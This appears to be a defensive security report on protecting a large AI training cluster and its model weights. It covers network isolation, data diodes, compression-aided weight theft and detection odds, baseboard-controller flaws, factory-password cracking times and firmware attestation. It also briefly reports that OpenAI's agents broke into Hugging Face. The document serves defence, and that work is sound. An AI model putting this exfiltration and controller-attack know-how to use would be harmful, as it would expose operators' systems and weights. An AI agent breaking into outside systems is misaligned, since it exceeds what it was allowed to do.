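|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps traffic apart | Switch settings | No shared equipment | Hardware that can only send one way |
| What defeats it | A mistake in the settings or a compromised switch | A machine or cable that joins the networks | Harmful traffic in the permitted direction |
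| Cost | Little equipment, careful configuration | More switches or longer cables | From about $70 in parts to over $100,000 each |
| Remote administration | Yes | Yes | No, because replies cannot return |

CISA accepts virtual networks as a way to take an interface off the internet. They offer weaker protection inside a cluster, because an attacker who takes over a shared switch controls every virtual network on it. Separate switches in the racks are therefore not enough if management traffic joins a shared spine, as it does in NVIDIA's SuperPOD design. If each of the 448 management switches had two uplinks, separating the three networks would take about 15 more 64-port switches, plus whatever connects them. That is a small addition to a cluster with nearly 20,000 management ports.

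A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A firewall cannot guarantee this, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in its software may be able to rewrite its rules. Commercial diodes, which militaries and nuclear power plants use, can cost more than $100,000. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built one for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter. The receiving converter has no fibre attached to its transmit port, which they covered with electrical tape.

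The drawback of a diode is that the receiver cannot request a lost packet again. When Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow. With netcat, a common and very simple transfer program, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded. Two more specialized programs, UDPcast and lidi, were unreliable with their default settings but reliable after adjustment. Story and den Besten also wrote their own program, which sends data redundantly and detects failed transfers. An operator who sends logs through a diode should number them so that missing ones can be noticed at the other end.

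A single diode can protect a system's secrets or protect it from corruption, depending on its direction, but not both. If data can only enter a system, an attacker who takes it over still can't steal its secrets through the network, whereas less trusted systems can't corrupt it if data can only leave. For example, an outgoing diode for logs keeps commands out, but an attacker inside the cluster could still send the weights through it.

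### RAND's inference design and what fits training

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides the facility into strict partitions and relies heavily on diodes to control the direction of data flow. Formally verified protocols govern exchanges between partitions, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols follow their specification. Each part of the design has only the features it needs.

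RAND says that operators could build such a facility today with proven technology. It also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the complete system is still unproven. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for many other uses.

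In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March talk by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices. They started with the losses to prevent and cut every step and feature they could do without. This left a custom system with fixed software and no networking, few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to general-purpose systems.

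Inference suits this approach because a request can enter through one diode and the answer can leave through another, while the weights stay inside. But the two diodes together form a two-way channel, so the software at each end has to ensure that only genuine answers leave. Formal verification is probably most valuable for this software.

Diodes are harder to use in training. They cannot sit between GPUs, because every GPU sends and receives gradients in every step, and management traffic also has to run both ways, because a BMC has to reply to commands. The practical solution is to keep all two-way training and management traffic inside one partition and put diodes at its edge. Training data could arrive through one diode, and logs and cooling readings could leave through another. At 1 gigabit a second, 100 terabytes of training data, for example, would take a little over nine days to transfer,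 so the operator would load it before the run.

Fixed software and minimal staff do not suit training, because researchers change their code often and hardware that fails daily needs technicians. The operator also needs at least one two-way path for administrators through the jump hosts, unless everyone works inside the isolated network, as in the air-gapped design that Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5.

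### How long it takes to steal the weights

Any path that carries data out can carry weights. The transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link. The invented cluster's 10-terabyte checkpoint includes training state that a thief doesn't need, so suppose the weights alone are 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

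Compressing the weights shortens these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a compressed model that needs retraining before it works. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold when measured from the usual 16 bits per parameter. They think up to 100-fold compression is possible and found signs that larger models compress better, but the evidence for large models mostly measures errors in the weights rather than the restored model's performance.

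| Speed of the exit | 2 TB, uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold (125 GB) | Compressed 100-fold (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 11.6 days | 44 hours |

Limiting how fast data can leave the network helps only if someone detects the theft before the transfer finishes. Brown and colleagues assume a constant daily chance of detection, *p*, so a thief who needs *T* days escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an assumed daily chance of 5% and a limit of 1 megabit a second, the thief has less than a 0.01% chance of getting the uncompressed weights out. The chance rises to 55% with 16-fold compression and 91% with 100-fold compression. An operator who set the limit based on the uncompressed size would badly overestimate the protection.

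*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that defenders benefit from the large size of the weights and the predictability of the traffic, while attackers benefit from the enormous number of requests that users normally make. On a cluster that only trains models, attackers have no user requests in which to hide exfiltration.

Besides user logins, the invented cluster might have outbound links for log export, software downloads, vendor support, remote monitoring of the cooling plant and emergency access. Operators may overlook these other links because they carry no user traffic. At 1 megabit a second each, all six links would together carry the uncompressed weights out in 31 days. The operator should therefore set one limit on the total outbound rate and divide it among the links.

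Logs alone could use up that total. If each of the cluster's 13,804 devices sent 100 bytes a second, the log link would need 11 megabits a second, enough to carry 2 terabytes out in 17 days. A link limited to 1 megabit a second would leave each device about nine bytes a second. The operator could keep the full logs inside, on storage that nobody can overwrite, and send out only alerts and summaries. Staff elsewhere would then have less information for investigations, and someone would have to visit the site to read the full logs.

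The limit on outbound bandwidth should be set on a device that an intruder cannot reconfigure from inside the cluster, ideally one whose hardware cannot exceed the limit. Staff then have to move the finished model out some other way, such as on encrypted disks carried by two people. An alarm should go off well before an outbound connection uses its daily allowance, which is 10.8 gigabytes at 1 megabit a second.

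### What laboratories say about their limits

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that they included restrictions on outbound traffic to help detect and prevent theft of the model weights. Anthropic's report called its implementation of these bandwidth controls "preliminary", and its section on monitoring doesn't give a rate. The company expected eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, according to a passage from the announcement reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, a third-party website.

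OpenAI described changes to its network boundaries in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that a single compromised workload can no longer open a path to the internet or to internal networks. It also reports that staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert about it is false.

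How much those 30 minutes matter depends on the outbound bandwidth. At 1 gigabit a second, 225 gigabytes can leave in half an hour, which is more than an entire 2-terabyte model compressed 16-fold to 125 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, the loss is 225 megabytes, plus whatever left before the alert.

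## Hardening the management controllers in servers

Separate networks limit which machines can send commands to a BMC, but many BMCs still accept commands from people who never logged in properly. The GB200 version of the hypothetical cluster has 12,096 of these controllers, and each one is a second way into a server.

### What a BMC can do to its server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and standby power lets it start before the server does. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), the slides of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, shows that a single login to the BMC lets an administrator control the server's power and firmware, use its keyboard and screen remotely, and boot it from any disk image.

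Some BMCs can also read the server's memory. *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) quoted the IPMI specification as allowing "full access to system memory and I/O space", but products vary. In 2019 researchers used iLO 4, an older HPE controller, to read encryption keys out of a locked machine. Moore found this kind of attack much harder on the ASPEED chips in many other BMCs. The IOMMU, a processor feature that restricts the memory each device can reach, can block such attacks, so operators should leave it on.

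Security software on a server runs under the server's operating system. The BMC is a separate computer, so that software cannot observe BMC logins or changes to the BMC's firmware. Some side effects are visible, since a forced restart stops the training job and a virtual disk shows up as a new USB device. But on a cluster where hardware fails daily, staff could easily mistake an unexplained restart for another fault.

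### The MegaRAC login bypass

Many server makers build their BMCs around MegaRAC, firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among them. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker who could reach the BMC's Redfish interface could use it to skip the login and act as an administrator.

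Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes what an intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could do, including altering firmware, trapping servers in endless restarts and damaging hardware with excessive voltage. Monitoring on the management network can still record which machines connect to a BMC, so Eclypsium's claim that network monitoring cannot detect such an attack is too strong.

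On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw on that list. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act. Eclypsium explained in a podcast that CISA adds an entry only after verifying a report of real use, so the listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw. It doesn't show who the attackers were or how many victims there were. CISA also rated the attack as automatable, in an assessment reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025). Automation matters at a site with thousands of identical controllers.

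NVIDIA's offensive security team had already found 18 flaws in AMI's widely used firmware and written nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The team worked without the source code. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and the firmware lacked several standard protections that would have made this harder. The BMC also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them.

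NVIDIA's team used the BMC to take over the server's operating system without any of its passwords. The team also turned off Secure Boot, which checks that a server starts only approved software. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them. The work covers only one firmware package, but NVIDIA was testing a supplier's component that its own systems depend on, and more buyers should probably do the same.

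### How many controllers are exposed

In July 2026 the Israeli security company Lava published a scan of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on the public internet. Its researchers searched Shodan, a catalogue of internet devices, for controllers that answered IPMI requests, on 6 May according to The Hacker News. Of the 36,872 controllers they found, 24,650 sent data derived from a password before the requester had logged in, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*.

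Under the IPMI 2.0 standard, a baseboard management controller (BMC) sends a password hash during login before the client has proved that it knows the password. An attacker can then test guesses against the hash on another computer, so the BMC registers no failed logins.

Lava estimated that attackers could crack about a third of the captured hashes using public wordlists or guesses based on factory password formats. It has less evidence about GPU companies. The researchers tested two neighbouring servers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and permits such tests. They recovered factory-format passwords from both servers and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure.

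runZero's August research looked for new flaws. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, turned the programs back into readable code and had several AI models search it. The project used 38 billion tokens in about a month, and most of the leads turned out to be wrong. The team tested the rest in emulators and on nine physical servers. It ended with 123 confirmed findings, of which nine were critical and 14 high. They cover 31 vendors, including some that make power and serial equipment, while the 35 security advisories drafted from them cover eight. Most of the flaws require a login first, but the products of three vendors had flaws that led from no login at all to administrator access.

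The estimate that one in three internal BMCs is open to easy attack rounds up the 30% in the DEF CON version of Moore's *Lights Out* slides. That figure counts devices with weak or default passwords, login bypasses or flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, but leaves out most of those that only leak password data. For devices that require no credential, the Black Hat slides give a rise from 8.3% to 29.2% instead of 12% to 30%, probably because they exclude weak passwords.

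These percentages do not predict the figures for a training cluster, because the internal sample comes from runZero's customers, whose servers vary in make and age, while the hypothetical cluster's controllers are nearly identical.

### Why the totals differ

| Count | Answered IPMI | Gave out password data |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, internet, May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 (67%) |
| Moore, internet, main scan | 40,634 | 24,129 (59%) |
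| Moore, internet, comparison with internal networks | 50,945 | 23,288 (46%) |
| Moore, internal sample | 72,996 | 61,817 (85%) |

Lava relied on one Shodan search for IPMI. Moore's main scan started from Shodan searches for 79 classes of device and then probed each address directly. Network World reports that he reached the larger internet total by combining Shodan results with IPMI probes across the whole range of ordinary internet addresses. The number of responding devices differs by method, but the number leaking password data is more reliable because it was between about 23,000 and 25,000 in all three internet counts.

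Moore's widest internet total, 126,151 hosts, also includes power units, serial console servers and 27,796 decoys that security researchers and others run to attract attackers. The scanner skipped the decoys, but they stayed in the total, which lowered the internet percentages. In his slides, Moore reports that 22.9% of internet devices require no credential, against 29.2% of internal devices. Excluding the decoys raises the internet share to about 29%, which removes most of the difference.

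Before the talk, runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* announced password hashes from 75% of 140,000 targets. The talk's slides report hashes from 47% of 130,448 internal devices, and they are the better source because they show how the team counted.

Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because the counts from 2013 disagree. Threatpost reported that year that Moore had found 308,000 BMCs with IPMI, but an academic census counted about 100,000. Fewer controllers are probably on the internet now, though nobody knows how many fewer.

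### OpenBMC and the state of the fixes

OpenBMC is open-source firmware that several companies adapt for their own BMCs. Network World reports that Intel and Google use it, as do Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs. Moore found that an OpenBMC login could fall back on a default key in the public code instead of the account's password, which let an attacker log in as any user. On 15 September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero blog post with the same title as the talks, announced critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. Some bypass the login, and others give an account more privileges than it should have.

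The invented cluster could be heavily exposed to these flaws. Two of the three BMCs in a GB200 tray are on its DPUs. If those DPUs are BlueField-3 cards, as is usual in these racks, 8,064 of the 12,096 controllers would run firmware based on OpenBMC. Moore includes BlueField-3 among his highlighted results.

| Flaw | Effect | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI 2.0 password disclosure (CVE-2013-4786) | Allows password guessing elsewhere | No patch, because the standard requires the behaviour |
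| NVIDIA's 18 findings in AMI firmware | From stolen passwords to control of the server | AMI issued patches |
| MegaRAC login bypass (CVE-2024-54085) | Administrator access without a login | Fixed in versions 12.7 and 13.5 |
| OpenBMC flaws of September 2026 | Login bypass, extra privileges | Treat as open until the vendor names a fixed version |
| runZero's other new findings | Varies | Largely unpatched in August |

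In its overview of the research, runZero says it will publish technical details as each vendor's disclosure process ends. Until then, it advises operators to follow the vendors' advisories and restrict access to unpatched equipment. Shared code makes this harder, because a fix in OpenBMC reaches a server only when its manufacturer releases new firmware.

A firmware update that fixes one flaw may leave another open. IBM uses its own version of OpenBMC in its Power servers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7254* (2026) lists firmware FW1110.20 as the fix for a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the BMC. But Enginsight's *CVE-2026-7868* includes the same version among those that let a read-only user become an administrator. An operator therefore has to check each firmware version against every open advisory.

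### Turning off IPMI

Moore puts disabling IPMI over the network first in his list of defences and recommends using only Redfish. The operator should turn IPMI off in each BMC's settings and also block its port, UDP 623, on the management switches, in case a factory reset or firmware update turns IPMI back on. Some monitoring tools still depend on IPMI, so the operator should find them before making the change.

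If a device needs IPMI, the operator can at least disable the old version 1.5, anonymous accounts and cipher suite 0, which requires no password. Moore found 1,576 devices on internal networks that still allowed a session using cipher suite 0. Disabling all three does not prevent the password disclosure, so only the management nodes that need IPMI should be able to reach the device.

Redfish also has serious flaws, including the MegaRAC bypass. Other web interfaces on BMCs are no safer. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 flaw, with a severity of 9.8, that let anyone who could send the controller a web request change an administrator's password. Redfish's advantage over IPMI is that vendors can patch such mistakes, whereas they cannot remove IPMI's password disclosure without breaking the standard.

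### Replacing factory passwords

Supermicro used to ship every BMC with the same password. It now prints a different one on each chassis, always consisting of ten capital letters. With 26 choices for each letter, the number of possible passwords is:

26^10 = 141,167,095,653,376, or about 1.4 × 10^14

Lava's researchers estimated that eight GPUs could try every possible password in an hour, at about 39 billion guesses a second, and would find the right one in half an hour on average. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a server with eight GPUs needed only 32 seconds to crack each captured response. According to Moore, some HPE passwords contain only eight digits.

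| Password | Possibilities | Time to try all at Lava's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 10^8 | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 capital letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour |
| 20 capital letters | 2.0 × 10^28 | 16 billion years |
| 20 letters of either case and digits | 7.0 × 10^35 | 5.7 × 10^17 years |

Doubling a password's length squares the number of possibilities, so even 20 random capital letters would take too long to guess. If all 16,128 GPUs in the hypothetical cluster were used for guessing, at the same speed per GPU, they would find a password of ten capital letters in under two seconds, but one of 20 would take up to 8 million years. This protection holds only if software picks the characters at random, because people tend to choose words and dates. IPMI 2.0 accepts passwords of at most 20 characters.

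Every BMC should have a different password. The value a BMC sends out during login depends on both the password and data specific to that session, so an attacker has to repeat the search for each controller. Eight GPUs could take up to an hour to find a ten-letter password, which would be enough if all the controllers shared it. Finding 12,096 different ones could take up to 504 days.

Installation is the right time to change the factory password, before the tray joins the management network. Operators who postpone it may never do it. Moore found that 694 HPE controllers in 84 organizations still used the factory password. Of these, 269 ran the latest firmware for their model, so someone had kept them up to date without changing the password.

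A strong password still leaves several problems. IPMI requires the BMC to store the password in a recoverable form, so an intruder who reaches the BMC's files may be able to read even a long one. The login bypasses in MegaRAC and OpenBMC work without the password. Moore also recommends a different username on each device, since an attacker usually needs a valid name to request the password data. But NVIDIA's team found that a BMC's response time could reveal valid usernames, which makes this measure less effective.

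### Giving each controller a certificate

A certificate lets a management node check that it is connected to the right BMC before it sends a password. Without that check, a compromised device on the management network could pose as a BMC and collect administrators' logins.

Moore counted 24,604 devices that still used the vendor's default certificate. On 13,669 devices, the private key that should prove the device's identity was in firmware anyone could download. Encryption with such a key offers little protection from an impostor, who can use the same key.

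It is safer for each BMC to generate its own private key, which never leaves the device. The BMC then sends a signing request to a certificate authority that the operator runs inside the cluster, and the provisioning software installs the signed certificate. The management nodes should then refuse to connect to any BMC whose certificate is missing or wrong. If certificates last a year, the hypothetical cluster has to renew about 33 a day, so renewal must be automatic.

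BMCs can also require a certificate from the management node. Moore found that AMI's public firmware contains a signing key AMI supplies for this purpose, so an attacker could make certificates that the BMC would accept. The operator has to add its own certificate authority to the BMC's trusted list and remove the vendor's.

### Closing the path from the server to its BMC

Most servers have an internal connection that lets the operating system manage the BMC. On many of them, a program with root (full administrator) access to the server can use this connection to add BMC accounts, change passwords or install firmware without logging in to the BMC. Moore describes this for KCS, OpenBMC's standard interface, and for HPE's equivalent.

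An intruder who gains root access through a training job can bypass the isolation of the management network. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes such an attack, which moves from the BMC to the management network and then, with shared passwords, to other servers. Rules that stop BMCs from contacting each other would block the direct route, but the intruder would still control the first BMC.

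The operator should therefore disable KCS or limit it to harmless commands. OpenBMC has a filter for this, which is off by default, and Lenovo lets operators set the interface's privilege level. Blocking the relevant drivers in the server's operating system is a useful second step, but it is weak by itself because an intruder with root access may be able to load them again. These restrictions will stop some tools from reading sensors or updating firmware from the server, so staff will have to do those jobs through Redfish.

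Researchers reported in 2019 that some ASPEED chips also have hardware connections that expose the BMC's memory to the server, the kind of flaw that Cloudflare described. Firmware can switch these connections off, but Moore warns in his DEF CON slides that an attacker can later undo some of the BMC's protections. Operators should ask their suppliers how each model handles this and avoid giving training jobs root access.

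### Disabling functions nobody uses

Every service on a BMC adds code that may contain flaws. Of the 126,151 internet hosts in Moore's main scan, 42% offered a remote screen or virtual disk, 18% offered SNMP (an older monitoring protocol) and 12% offered a serial console. Operators who install a cluster's servers over the network rarely need any of these day to day.

The operator can keep virtual disks and remote screens disabled and enable them on a single BMC during a repair. A timer should turn them off again, because technicians forget to do it. SNMP should stay off unless a monitoring system depends on it. Moore found a Huawei controller with a default SNMP key that gave full administrator rights and still worked after a password reset.

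Some BMC functions that an intruder could misuse are harder to do without. Someone with a BMC login may be able to restore a doctored configuration file or, as TechSpot reports, install older firmware with known flaws. Using firmware that accepts only signed, current versions addresses the downgrade problem. The operator can also limit the restore function to one tightly controlled account, if the BMC allows it. NVIDIA's findings also support setting a password on the server's start-up settings, so that someone using the remote screen cannot turn off Secure Boot without it.

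### Logging commands and checking the settings

Each BMC should send its log to a separate server as events happen. The log should cover logins, account changes, firmware updates, power commands and virtual disks. NVIDIA recommends watching for changes in firmware, configuration and login behaviour.

Routine sensor readings would overwhelm such a log. If the management software reads every BMC's sensors once a minute, the hypothetical cluster generates about 17.4 million requests a day. A sensible compromise is to log every command that changes something but keep only daily totals of the readings, with an alarm if a management node suddenly reads far more than usual.

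A BMC's own log is of limited use once an attacker controls the BMC. iLOBleed, malicious software that researchers found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021, faked the controller's firmware upgrade and stayed in place. The management nodes should therefore log every command they send, and the switches should log every connection to a BMC. A connection with no matching command deserves investigation, particularly since requests for password data may leave no trace in the BMC's log.

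These settings also have to stay in place. An expert quoted in SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers* says BMCs almost never appear in ordinary inventories or vulnerability scans. Configuring the invented cluster's controllers by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 2,016 hours, or about a year of one person's work. A script is the only practical way to do it, and the operator should try it on one tray and then one rack before the rest. If the script succeeds on 99.9% of the controllers, 12 will still have their old settings. A nightly check should read the settings back from every BMC and test from the network that IPMI is off. A tray that fails the check should not receive new jobs until someone has fixed it.

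## Checking and updating firmware

A nightly check of BMC settings is unreliable if an intruder has replaced the BMC's firmware, because the new firmware can report whatever settings the operator expects. Compromised firmware on GPUs, network cards and drives can do the same. The operator therefore needs evidence from a part of the device that the intruder could not change.

The standard guidance is NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193). They recommend protection (keeping unauthorized firmware out), detection (finding firmware that has changed anyway) and recovery (restoring a good copy). In the 2017 draft, a server counts as resilient only if every device it needs to work can do all three. The guidelines are mainly for manufacturers. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), which announced the final version, suggests also using them in purchasing,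 and an operator probably has the most influence before it pays.

### From power-on to a signed report

A root of trust is hardware whose keys and first code nobody can alter. Every later check depends on it, and NIST warns in the draft that nobody can detect it misbehaving. Read-only memory protects the first code from tampering but also stops the manufacturer from fixing a bug in that code.

Most roots of trust are proprietary. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is the specification of an open one, which chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. In simplified form, a device with such a root of trust starts like this:

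1. The power comes on, and the chip runs code from its read-only memory.
2. That code loads the next piece of firmware and checks its signature. The manufacturer made the signature with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key or a fingerprint of it.
3. The code computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This is the measurement, and the chip stores it before running the firmware.
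4. The new firmware loads, checks and measures the piece after it, and so on until the device is running.
5. A verifier, which is a separate computer, sends the device a random number. The device returns its measurements and the number, signed with its own key.
6. The verifier traces the device's certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

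Checking the signature can stop unauthorized firmware from running. Measuring stops nothing, but it lets the operator find out which version ran.

Caliptra also ties the signing keys to the firmware. Each chip starts with its own secret, and at each stage it computes a new one:

new secret = HMAC(old secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret with other data. The chip derives each stage's signing key from that stage's secret, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the approved version. The calculation for the first firmware stage also includes the chip's security state, so a chip with debugging unlocked has a different identity from a locked one, even if both run the same firmware.

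The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a common standard for steps 5 and 6. The device and the verifier agree on a version and cryptographic algorithms, the device sends its certificates, and the verifier requests signed measurements. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier valid response. In many servers the BMC requests the measurements, which is a problem if the BMC itself may be compromised. It is safer for a verifier elsewhere on the management network to choose the random number and check the signature, with the BMC only relaying messages.

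CHIPS Alliance also requires two signatures on Caliptra's own firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner. If the chip's fuses (memory that can be written only once) hold a fingerprint of the owner's key, the chip will start firmware only if it has both signatures. A thief with the vendor's signing key would still need the owner's. The operator has to guard and back up the owner's key, since losing it could prevent future updates.

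*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, describes version 1.0 of Caliptra as covering identity and measurement and version 2.1 as a complete security subsystem. According to CHIPS Alliance, the additions include a way to transfer ownership and a way to load firmware during recovery. Chips take years to design, so the racks in the invented cluster probably would not contain version 2.1.

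### Which parts of a GPU tray can attest

NIST's draft lists more than a dozen kinds of component that may carry firmware, including power supplies and fans. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has guidance on secure start-up that covers all changeable firmware in a system's devices. Attestation, the signed report in steps 5 and 6, covers less firmware than that guidance does.

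| Part | Number in a GB200 tray | Can it sign a report on its firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 4 | Yes |
| DPU | 2 | Yes, on recent NVIDIA models |
| Adapter for the GPU fabric | 4 | Yes, on recent NVIDIA models |
| CPU start-up firmware | 2 | Usually, through a separate security chip |
| BMC | 3 | Only with a root of trust that measures it |
| Solid-state drive | Varies | Some data-centre models |
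| Programmable logic, voltage regulators, fans | Varies | Generally not |

Support depends on the exact model and firmware version, so the operator should have the supplier demonstrate it on a delivered tray. The first five rows cover 15 parts per tray, or 60,480 across the 4,032 trays. If a verifier checked 20 at a time and each check took a second, one pass through the cluster would take about 50 minutes.

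NIST's draft allows a part that cannot protect itself to rely on another device for protection. For example, a BMC could check the signature on new programmable logic before writing it to the chip. This is only as trustworthy as the BMC. Protecting programmable logic matters because, as NIST notes, corrupting it can leave a machine unable to start.

### The Supermicro validation bypass

Signature checks can fail because of a mistake in the code that performs them. In January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw, found by NVIDIA's offensive security team, that let altered BMC firmware pass as genuine. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that researchers at the firmware security company Binarly had bypassed the patch on one motherboard and found a similar flaw on another. The check relied on a table in each firmware image that listed the sections its signature covered, and an attacker could change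 that table.

The second motherboard, the X13SEM-F, had a root-of-trust feature that should have caught the altered firmware when the BMC next started. But the feature checked only the bootloader, a small program that loads the BMC's operating system, so Binarly's modified operating system started normally.

Supermicro needed three rounds of patches, because Binarly bypassed the next fixes too.

| Disclosed or patched | Flaw | Motherboard tested | Result |
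|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | Binarly bypassed the fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | Binarly bypassed the fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | Binarly bypassed the fix |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | Fixed in version 01.08.08 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | Binarly confirmed the fix in version 01.06.10 |

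Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the January 2026 firmware solves the problem, with two reservations. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and the new checks on the X13SEM-F run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with root access might be able to bypass them.

The Hacker News (2025) gives the two September flaws moderate severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4. An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an administrator who can be tricked into installing a doctored file. But a successful attack gives lasting control of the BMC and access to the server. CISA rated the technical impact of both flaws as total and listed no known exploitation, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and GCVE (2025).

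Binarly sells tools that scan firmware, so it benefits from alarming results, but Supermicro confirmed each of its findings. The research covers two motherboards and no GPU trays. Ivanov writes that a wide range of Supermicro products use the X12STW-F's method of checking firmware, so buyers of Supermicro racks have reason to ask which method their trays use.

Ivanov recommends comparing each downloaded file's hash with the one the vendor publishes. This would expose an altered file even if the BMC's own check accepted it, but it doesn't stop an intruder who uploads firmware directly. Defending against that requires a root of trust that measures all of the BMC's firmware, so the operator should ask the supplier which sections the root of trust covers.

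### When a correct check still misses the problem

A valid signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is safe. The MegaRAC firmware with the login bypass CVE-2024-54085 was an official release, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted it.

Signatures alone do not prevent downgrades either, because old releases remain validly signed after the manufacturer has fixed their flaws. Binarly downgraded the firmware on the X13SEM-F in this way before the final fixes. NIST's draft requires devices to be able to block unauthorized downgrades. Some chips do this by recording a minimum version number in fuses, which cannot be reset. If an update proves faulty after the minimum has been raised, the operator may be unable to return to the earlier version. The operator should therefore raise the minimum only after the new version has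 run across the cluster for a while.

NIST's draft also describes devices that allow a firmware downgrade only when someone is physically present. That stops remote attackers from downgrading the firmware, but reversing a bad update on all 4,032 trays would take 336 hours of work at five minutes a tray.

The list of approved measurements can also cause trouble. Suppose a supplier switches to a new firmware version partway through an order and forgets to send its measurement. If 1% of the trays run that version, about 40 will fail the check. Staff under pressure may simply add the unfamiliar values to the list, and one of them could come from an intruder's firmware. The manufacturer should supply and sign new values, and a second person should approve each change. The list also needs to cover settings, because a measurement of the code alone would not show that somebody had turned off Secure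 Boot.

Measurements can also become outdated. In slides from the Future of Memory and Storage conference (2025), devices take measurements at a cold start or after a firmware update. An intruder who exploits a flaw weeks later can change the code running in memory without changing the stored firmware. The device will keep reporting its original measurements, however often the verifier requests them. Restarting the device removes malicious code that exists only in memory, so hardware failures that stop the job are a good opportunity to restart trays that have run for a long time. The flaw remains, though, and the intruder may exploit it again.

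### What confidential computing hides

Attestation shows which firmware a server started with but does not prevent an administrator from reading the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as processing data in a hardware-protected environment that keeps out operators, operating systems and hackers.

In confidential computing mode, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. A GPU in this mode blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU. The model's owner keeps the weights encrypted in storage, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the CPU and GPU have attested that they are running approved firmware in this mode.

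With confidential computing, a hostile BMC or an administrator with root access to the host would get encrypted data when reading the server's memory. Either could still turn the machine off, see how busy it is, and see how much data it exchanges. Confidential computing also doesn't help against a malicious software package or an administrator who can change the training program, since both work inside the protected environment.

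The hardware in the invented cluster may not support confidential computing for a whole job. In January 2026 NVIDIA presented its Vera Rubin racks as the first to offer confidential computing across an entire rack, so an operator with GB200 or GB300 racks should assume that the feature is missing until the supplier demonstrates it. Gradients that travel between racks need their own encryption.

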